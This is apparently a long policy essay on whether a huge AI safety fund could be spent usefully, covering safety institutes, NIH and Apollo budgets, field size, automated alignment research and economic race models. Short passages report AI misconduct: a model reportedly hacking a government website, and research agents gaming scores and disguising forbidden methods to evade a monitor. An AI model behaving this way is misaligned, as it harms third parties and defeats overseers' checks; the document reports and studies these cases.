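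CAISI is easy to reshape in this way because Congress has never passed a law establishing it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do so, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not make a lab or a president listen to its advice.

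In Britain, the outcome has so far been better than feared. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge warned that political support for AISI had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, for polling and press work to defend Britain's safety institutions. Within months, the Chancellor announced the extra £120 million.

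Accidents and security scares probably contributed more to this than press work did. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the increase alongside security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and mentions a rogue OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Obernolte cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face when he argued for a larger CAISI. Funding prompted by such incidents may be cut after a few years without them, even if the funding is what prevented them.

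### Safety as help for the economy

Ministers and officials often defend this spending as a way to sell more AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, promoted the Alignment Project by calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The government presented a £5 million AISI research fund in similar terms, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Two American officials are blunter in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), saying that NIST wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Under the same request, CAISI would also test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

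This argument has helped CAISI. The administration asked for two and a half times as much money for the centre in a budget that would cut NIST by 28 percent, not counting projects requested by individual members of Congress. But the argument causes a problem when safety conflicts with sales. Suppose CAISI finds that a new American model will help amateurs make a dangerous virus, and the lab needs four months to fix it, while a Chinese company is about to release a model that is almost as good. An official whose budget depends on American dominance would have a reason to let the American model out before it is fixed, or at least to avoid writing the memo that would delay it.

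A milder version of this conflict shaped the executive order on testing that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft would have invited labs to give the government 90 days with a new model before its public launch. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry was worried this would delay products. Trump called off the signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The final order asks labs to give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it states that the tests must not be read as a licence requirement. In its opening section, the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

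The tests are also voluntary and secret. Officials had 60 days to design the process, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that they finished by early August but have not published it, and that neither they nor the labs have to release results or say which labs took part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that the government could publish the rules while keeping the tests secret. For decades, it has published the technical thresholds that trigger an export-control review while keeping its methods classified.

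The order is mixed evidence. Fear of delay cut the proposed testing time by two thirds, which supports the sceptics. But even this administration, which dislikes regulating AI, created a system for testing models before release once they could break into networks. OpenAI put its Astra model through a review, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called productive. De Mooy also notes that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days in the summer, so it will sometimes slow a leading American lab. However, CAISI seems to have had little influence on that decision, which Transformer attributes mostly to a contest among people with access to the president.

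### Medical research: a doubled budget that stopped growing

Two large American programmes give some idea of what happens to public money after a surge. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had bipartisan support in Congress for doubling its budget in five years. Congress did so almost exactly:

| Fiscal year | NIH budget (billion dollars, rounded) |
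|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 |
| 1999 | 15.6 |
| 2000 | 17.8 |
| 2001 | 20.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 |
| 2003 | 27.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 |
| 2006 | 28.6 |
| 2007 | 29.2 |

The budget then rose only about 7 percent from 2003 to 2007, while consumer prices rose about 13 percent. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories when the budget was growing faster, and those scientists now competed for money that bought a little less each year. The share of research grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006.

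Still, Congress did not reverse the doubling. That is encouraging for optimists, because a safety fund that reached $50 billion and then lost 1 or 2 percent a year to inflation would have achieved most of what its supporters wanted.

This money didn't need a foreign rival to sustain it, because everyone has relatives who get ill, patients' groups lobby for research on particular diseases, and most members of Congress have a university or hospital nearby that receives NIH grants. The doubling also began when the federal government was running a surplus. AI safety has no comparable group of supporters yet. A large fund would soon create one, because its grants would support thousands of jobs, but people whose jobs depended on the grants would defend them whether or not the research made AI safer.

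### Apollo: a rival and a finishing line

The Apollo programme, which put Americans on the Moon, had a rival from the start. President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Money followed very quickly:

| Fiscal year | Apollo budget (billion dollars, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.16 |
| 1963 | 0.62 |
| 1964 | 2.27 |
| 1965 | 2.61 |
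| 1966 | 2.97 |
| 1967 | 2.92 |
| 1968 | 2.56 |
| 1969 | 2.03 |
| 1970 | 1.69 |
| 1971 | 0.91 |
| 1972 | 0.60 |
| 1973 | 0.08 |

Apollo's budget peaked three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969 and had fallen by almost a third by fiscal 1969. It fell partly because engineers had finished designing the rockets and needed less money to fly them. But Congress did not move the savings to other space projects. NASA's total budget fell from about $5.2 billion in 1965 to $3.0 billion in 1974, while prices rose by more than half. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings.

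The Soviet Union was still building its own Moon rocket when the cuts began. Rivalry had helped to start the funding but could not keep it at its peak once America seemed to be winning and the Vietnam War was competing for money. Rivalry can also bring funding back. The Senate committee's November bill gives $8.3 billion to Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, so that the United States "wins the race against China to the Moon".

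The comparison with AI safety fails because Apollo's money went to the rockets that would beat the Soviet Union. The closest AI equivalent is spending on more capable models and the data centres that run them, such as the $46 billion in the defence request. Fear of China is a good argument for that spending but a much weaker one for research that might delay a release. It does support some safety work, such as protecting models from theft and testing Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, which is part of what NIST wants CAISI to do with its larger budget.

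Apollo also had a clear end point. After the Moon landing, Congress could see that the programme had succeeded and could stop funding it. AI safety has no such end point, because each new generation of models needs to be made safe again. This removes one reason to end the funding, but it also means that a safety agency can never show voters an achievement comparable to the landing.

The NIH and Apollo both started with larger budgets, relative to their targets, than public AI safety programmes have today. Going from $100 million a year to $50 billion is a 500-fold increase. That would take about 45 years at the pace of the NIH doubling. At the pace of Apollo's first four years of growth, it would take eight or nine years, and the hypothetical ten-year fund would be nearly over by then.

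## Whether safety research can absorb very large sums

Even if a fund raised $50 billion a year, the field's absorptive capacity would limit how much of it safety researchers could turn into useful work. The benefit of extra funding would shrink gradually. The first million dollars might pay a strong researcher who had no funding, while later millions might pay weaker researchers or raise the salaries of people who would have done the same work anyway.

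Four things limit how much money safety research can absorb: trained researchers, people who can lead them, compute, and access to the newest models. Funders can buy compute fairly easily if they can wait for delivery. But they can't produce experienced researchers within months, and a lab can refuse to share an unreleased model however much they offer.

### How many people work on AI safety

The best recent count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that there were about 600 full-time jobs in technical AI safety in September 2025 and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical staff grew by about 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025.

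The count covers 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. For organisations that also do other work, the count uses a guess at how many staff work on safety. It misses many researchers who study the same problems at universities or companies that don't describe their work as AI safety. It also has some errors, such as listing the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

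Estimates for the labs vary even more. The 2025 count has 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The research firm Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three labs and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports, and used a broader definition of safety that included security and protecting users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called its figures too low but wouldn't give their own. The true number of technical safety researchers could well be double the 600 in the 2025 count, but that would not change the argument below.

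AI safety has plenty of beginners, but the experienced researchers needed to supervise them are hard to hire. An estimated 2,000 or more people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that measures what new AI models can do. She told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but is held back by a shortage of talent, even though it advertises salaries of up to $503,000. A Chinese report of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), puts METR's staff at 35, compared with 31 in the 2025 count.

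The labs compete for the same people. Anthropic advertises $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers, and OpenAI offers similar pay plus shares for a job reducing the risks of its models, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an article in the Korean newspaper 세계일보. If a fund offers more, the labs can raise their pay too, and some of the fund's money then goes to higher salaries for the same researchers.

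### Scaling up one large grant

The grant to Resolution gives a rough idea of what a new research organisation costs. Coefficient's Alexander Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026). Resolution wants better reasons to trust an AI system than its good behaviour in tests. It plans to combine experiments with mathematical theories of how models learn, and to have AI systems do much of the work.

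Coefficient Giving's largest technical safety grant, to Resolution, is worth up to $160 million. The base is $108 million, and the other third depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, but hiring will take much longer. When it launched in June 2026, Resolution aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years.

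The announcement gives no end date for the grant and no compute budget, so any cost per researcher needs an assumption. If the full $160 million had to support the planned staff for two years, it would provide $80 million a year:

| Staff at Resolution | Cost per person per year (million dollars) | People a $50 billion fund could support |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | 25,000 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 37,500 |
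| 80 | 1.0 | 50,000 |

These costs cover pay, compute, offices, security and a small budget for grants to other groups. They would be higher in the first two years, when Resolution is still hiring, and lower if the grant has to last longer.

Funding for the research group FAR.AI works out to a similar figure, roughly $1 million per researcher. The group obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). However, the money also pays for a policy team, workshops and at least 20 fellows a year, and it may have to last several years.

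At these prices, the hypothetical fund would need 25,000 to 50,000 people, at least twice the total staff of the four labs in Glass.ai's count. If the number of technical researchers kept growing by 21 percent a year from 600, it would reach that range in 20 to 23 years. If it doubled every year, as FAR.AI planned to do, it would take five to six and a half years. But an organisation can double by hiring from others in the field, which doesn't increase the field's total.

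Funding all 600 researchers at Resolution's rate would cost $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. This is close to the $0.92 billion that Chuzeville thinks the field could use in 2028. Donors already expect to give about that much, so most of a $50 billion fund would have to pay people who don't yet work on AI safety.

Some of those people exist, such as Daniel Murfet, a founder of Resolution who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. A large fund could pay more mathematicians, computer scientists and the labs' own capability researchers to move into alignment. Hiring the capability researchers would also help by taking people out of the race, until the labs replaced them.

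### Leaders, grantmakers and access

Finding people who can run all these teams is harder. The fund's annual budget would pay for 625 organisations the size of Resolution, which has a founding team of seven. With founding teams of that size, they would need more than 4,000 founders, about seven times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count.

Resolution's founders already worked in the field, most of them on AISI's alignment team or at Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. Its research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist. Some of the grant therefore pays experienced people to continue their alignment work somewhere else, with more money. Resolution admits that the field is short of experienced researchers who could help found organisations and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need much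 mentoring, so it will train few of the leaders a larger field would need.

Funders also need staff to find projects, assess them and sometimes recruit founders to run them. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. If 60 people had to give away $50 billion a year, each would be responsible for over $800 million.

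Adding grantmakers has worked well so far. Coefficient tripled its technical safety team, and its grants in that area rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team believes the money did about as much good per dollar as before, which suggests the field could use more money than it was getting. But this is the team's opinion of its own grants, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if spending were 350 times as large. Peter Favaloro, who worked on these grants at Coefficient, said a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back. But he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding when his team looked for ones it had missed.

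Access to the newest models depends on the labs. Resolution expects some of the best models to stay out of general use for long periods after labs build them. It says labs may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security, and that in some cases the decision may not be the lab's alone. A large grant can pay for the security but doesn't oblige anyone to share the model. Outsiders who get access still need the lab's permission to publish. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted the part about possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

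### Using compute instead of people

If researchers are scarce and compute isn't, a fund could pay for AI systems to do the research. Half of the $50 billion would be almost three times what Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research compute in 2025. If automated research works, Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its first funding target of $100 million to $150 million, mainly to run more AI agents.

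The best evidence for this approach comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an Anthropic study published in August 2026. It tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards).

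For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. A method that raised a model from 60 percent to 80 percent on a test had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so closing 40 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another would give 20 percent. A method that made no progress on any one of the tests scored zero overall. The scoring system also rejected methods that clearly made the model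 worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But they often fell far short of a complete fix. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed about 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

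Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The 28 human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. And the human researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, or as motivated as they would be at a lab. The comparison suggests that agents can try many ideas cheaply, but it doesn't show that one agent can replace one researcher.

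In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit for the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test is more relevant to the future, because people will need to align models more capable than the ones helping them.

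The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance, but in some they disguised forbidden methods to get past the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that agents that pursued high scores more strongly might try harder.

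The low cost is good for safety but makes it harder to spend a large fund this way. Five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960 per fault, excluding GPUs and the other agents that helped. At $4 an hour per agent, $50 billion would run 1.4 million agents all year, far more than anyone needs for ten faults with good tests. To spend that much usefully, funders would need harder problems, such as faults that appear only after an agent has worked alone for days, or faults with no test.

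AI may be least reliable on those problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong and can't easily check, such as whether a model that is honest in tests will still be honest when it controls a company's computers. Agents learn from human approval, so the mistakes left in their work will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Running more copies of an agent doesn't solve this, because the copies miss the same mistakes. Later experiments would expose such mistakes in most sciences, but alignment researchers may not discover them until a dangerous model has been released.

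Capability researchers have an easier time because they can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. According to thezvi, METR found that capability progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than popular forecasts predict. Even if METR is right, alignment research hasn't necessarily sped up as much.

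Irving and his colleague Jacob Pfau co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, then helped found Resolution to attempt what the paper warns about. They hope mathematical theory will help them spot false progress that experiments alone would miss, but Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time. The field can probably absorb much more money by buying compute for problems that have reliable tests. For other problems, experienced people still have to judge whether the agents' work is right, and the field has few such people.

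### Replacing the labs' own spending

Even when the money pays for useful research, labs can offset some of the benefit by cutting their own safety spending. Suppose a lab plans to spend $100 million on safety testing next year, and a fund offers to pay $60 million of it. If the lab cuts its own safety budget to $40 million, the same testing takes place and the lab has $60 million more for capability research, which is called complete crowding out.

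To measure how often this happens, outsiders would need to know what labs spent on safety before and after a large grant, and what they had planned to spend. The labs won't even say how many safety staff they have. In the available examples, labs contribute alongside other funders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for AISI's Alignment Project. FAR.AI's funders include the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. METR gets free computing credits from the major labs, but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* These examples don't show whether the labs would have spent more if charities and governments had spent less.

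Still, replacing the labs' current safety budgets could waste most of a small fund but, by a rough calculation, only a small share of a $50 billion one. If each of the 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's count cost $1 million a year, the total would be about $370 million, less than 1 percent of the fund. If the true cost were ten times higher, because of uncounted staff and compute, it would be about 7 percent. The larger risk is that the fund would replace future spending that labs would otherwise have had to make as their models became more dangerous. A funder can reduce that risk by paying for work labs are unlikely to pay for themselves, such as independent research that might embarrass them.

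### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also helps labs build better products. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Irving helped develop it at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Resolution calls it the main alignment technique in use today. It also helped turn language models that only continued a piece of text into assistants people would pay for.

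Tests can have this effect too. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. It publishes the results to help the public and policymakers understand how fast AI is advancing, but according to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores.

The automated-researcher study could also help with both goals. Several of the ten faults, such as making unsupported claims or obeying instructions hidden in a document, also put customers off. Chen and colleagues have released their code, and a lab could probably adapt it to improve a model's score on a coding test instead of a safety test.

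These cases show that safety research can raise capability, but not how much sooner more capable models arrived as a result. The overlap also has a benefit, because if a safer model is also a better product, the safety tax is small or even negative and a lab will adopt the research voluntarily. Whether the lab then uses the gain to move faster depends on competition.

Funders can favour work with less commercial value, such as ways of detecting deception, or ask researchers to keep some results private. Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, after reviewing whether a result could be misused. Its most ambitious work may be the hardest to review, because a theory that predicted how training shapes a model's behaviour could also help a lab train a more capable model.

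## How racing labs respond when safety work gets more money

When somebody else's research makes a lab's models safer, the lab can keep to its old schedule and enjoy the lower risk, or it can speed up. Nobody has made a very large grant for safety research, so nobody has seen which choice labs would make after one. The best evidence comes from economists' models of races. These show how a lab would behave under certain assumptions, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

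### Why teams in a race cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

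Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The less capable team wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and its AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

How much teams cut safety depends partly on how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, while if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins and has no reason to cut safety.

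A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, these two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. If there are two teams and e is halved to 0.5, both take full precautions.

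A race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams know both. When both capabilities are known, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead, so a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

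### Two kinds of safety research

Armstrong and colleagues did not include an outside funder, but one can be added to the example with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1. Suppose a grant pays for research that makes precautions quicker, such as a test that takes one month instead of three, so that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a fifth less than before. Skipping precautions then gives a team less of an advantage, so both teams raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.625. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 37.5 percent.

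Suppose the grant pays for research that makes skipped precautions less dangerous, such as a way to limit the damage when an untested model misbehaves. Each missing unit of safety then adds 20 percent less risk. If the teams behaved as before, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 40 percent. But cutting corners still gives a team the same advantage and is now less risky, so both teams lower their safety level to 0.25. This raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent, which is higher than it was before the grant.

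The research organisation GovAI built the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* to explore whether a safety breakthrough would always lead to safer systems, even if every developer knew about it and could use it cheaply. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, but adds that more research can reduce risk in several ways.

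An outcome as bad as the second grant's is probably rare, because even a tiny lead decides the race in the example. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object that the team with the slightest edge always wins in the Armstrong model, while real research involves a lot of luck. They find that races are usually safer when small leads matter less. They also object to the model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI is dangerous too, each team has a reason to leave the precautions to the other.

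### What a racing lab demands for a month of delay

Gan's model includes both changes. A lead helps a lab but doesn't guarantee victory, and any lab can cause the catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. About three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

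Delay lowers the risk only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. In the baseline, a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard to make up for what the lab loses by waiting. Gan calls this minimum the lab's hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
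| N | Number of competing labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25 percent |
| κ (kappa) | Contest strength, or how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning | 0.075 (7.5 percent) |
| π (pi) | Share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Three level labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance. The prize is worth three times the amount each lab keeps whether it wins or loses.

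The first part of the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent, and the second is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent. A racing lab would therefore accept a month of delay only if it lowered the total hazard over the period by at least 0.0825, or 8.25 percent. Under a common rule that set the same pace for every lab, the labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as much.

The discount rate is multiplied by three because of the hazard externality, meaning that each lab ignores the protection its restraint gives the other two. The 8.25 percent is the hazard that would disappear if all three labs slowed down by a month. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of that, because it makes only its own models less dangerous, but it still bears the full loss from waiting.

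Competition accounts for most of a lab's reason not to wait. A lab that waits a month loses some of its chance of winning the prize to its two rivals. If a common rule delays all the labs equally, none gains ground. One of them will win the prize however fast they go, so competition gives the industry as a whole no reason to hurry.

Gan also removes each force separately to see how much difference it makes:

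| Who sets the pace | Research share (percent of compute) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard they create | 3.1 | about 37 | 33 |
| Racing labs whose speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

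Labs race at full speed only when the contest between them is combined with the hazard externality, which leads each lab to ignore two thirds of the damage. A lab that ignores that much damage has little reason to give up even a modest gain from speed, and the contest makes the gain large. Because the two forces act together, it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from each. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the unlimited common rule if it is removed first, but 39 percent if the hazard externality is removed first.

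### More safety effort, faster labs

Safety spending enters the model through the share of compute that labs use for safety research. Gan raises that share at every lab and lets the labs choose how much of the rest to put into capability research:

| Safety share at every lab (percent) | Research share when labs race (percent) | Chance of catastrophe when labs race (percent) | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule (percent) |
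|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75.0 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

Labs respond to more safety funding by speeding up. When safety research improves, an extra month of waiting removes less danger, but a head start is rewarded as much as before. Under the model's formula for arrival dates, a research share of 75 percent would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16.

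The higher safety share still lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points, to 53.6 percent. According to the model's equations, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent. Racing faster therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the potential reduction.

The result is similar if safety researchers learn more from the same amount of compute. If they learn 25 percent more each month, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the labs didn't speed up in response. If researchers learn twice as much, the chance falls to 44 percent, compared with about 32 percent at the old pace. Across the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

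In this model, competition reduces the benefit of safety spending but doesn't cancel it. The spending was meant to make each month of racing less dangerous, and about three quarters of the benefit survived. But five times the safety effort didn't slow the race at all, and racing remained dangerous. The remaining risk is above 50%, which is 13 times the risk under a common rule with the same safety share.

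A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models the same kind of effort when labs can't speed up. A regulator takes the extra safety compute from customers, while capability research keeps to its original schedule. Most of the extra effort comes early, so that the knowledge protects more of what follows. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. Customers lose services worth about two months of average use during the takeoff period.

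### Fitting a grant into the model

None of these calculations includes an outside funder, so treating a grant as a higher safety share is an interpretation. It fits best when a fund pays for compute that the labs use for safety research. Funding researchers outside the labs may be closer to making safety research more productive. The offset is about the same size under either interpretation.

The bigger difficulty is that Gan holds the safety share fixed, so a lab in the model can't accept a grant and cut its own safety budget. If real labs did this, the grant would lose some of its benefit in addition to what it loses when labs speed up. Suppose labs cut their own safety spending by a quarter of the grant, then lost 30 percent of the remaining gain by going faster. If benefits rose in proportion to spending, a little over half of the grant's benefit would be left.

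The model also assumes steeply diminishing returns: giving safety researchers five times the share of a lab's compute makes them learn only about 1.6 times as fast. Their learning depends on the share of compute they get, not the amount, so researchers with a 5 percent share learn no faster at the end of the 18 months than at the start, even though each lab's compute grows eightfold. If the amount matters, as it probably does for experiments on large models, a fund that bought a lot of compute could achieve more than these figures suggest.

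### One careful lab, or one lab fewer

If a funder paid one lab to slow to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is only 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The other two labs would cut their own research share from 50 to 35 percent, because with one rival far behind they would have less to gain from racing. If the prize were smaller, though, a rival might respond to a little restraint by going slightly faster.

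*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that restraint can spread. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, competitors in their model slow down when one company can convince them that it will move more cautiously and invest more in safety. Convincing them is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how it uses its compute.

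In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe also depends heavily on the number of labs. Two racing labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four labs put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk about as much as multiplying every lab's safety share by five.

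In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources to spend as it likes always brings very capable AI sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk, because they put enough of the extra money into safety. Above a critical number of firms, it raises the risk. At that point the firms expect the technology to do them more harm than good, but each keeps racing because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit it anyway. A grant with no conditions could therefore help in an industry with two or three labs and do harm in one with many. A fund that pays only for safety work avoids some of this danger, unless the labs respond by moving their own money out of safety.

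Publishing research could also slow the labs. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real labs publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan took the main inputs (the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are that group's judgements, and Gan did not estimate them from data. Gan is the sole author of the working paper, and used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output.

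The model's weakest input is κ, the strength of the contest between labs. Gan chose its value so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how much a head start must be worth if labs race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. If κ is halved, labs put 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. That is lower than the risk under the original κ even after a fivefold increase in the safety share. Uncertainty about how strongly labs compete therefore changes the estimated risk more than safety spending does.

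Many people would also reject the assumption that full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A second version of the model sets that chance at 25 percent. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 1.7 percent of the hazard. That is about seven times what a common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the 75 percent case. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 points, to 3.8 percent, compared with a 69-point reduction in the 75 percent case. Gan's tests of extra safety effort start from the 75 percent case, so it is unclear what share of the gain labs would give back in the milder one.

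The model can't be fitted properly at still lower levels of danger, because below about 12 percent its labs would put more than half their compute into research even if speed didn't affect who won. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed and the surveys do not. But for someone who thinks the danger is that low, this model is not a sound way to predict how labs would respond to a grant.

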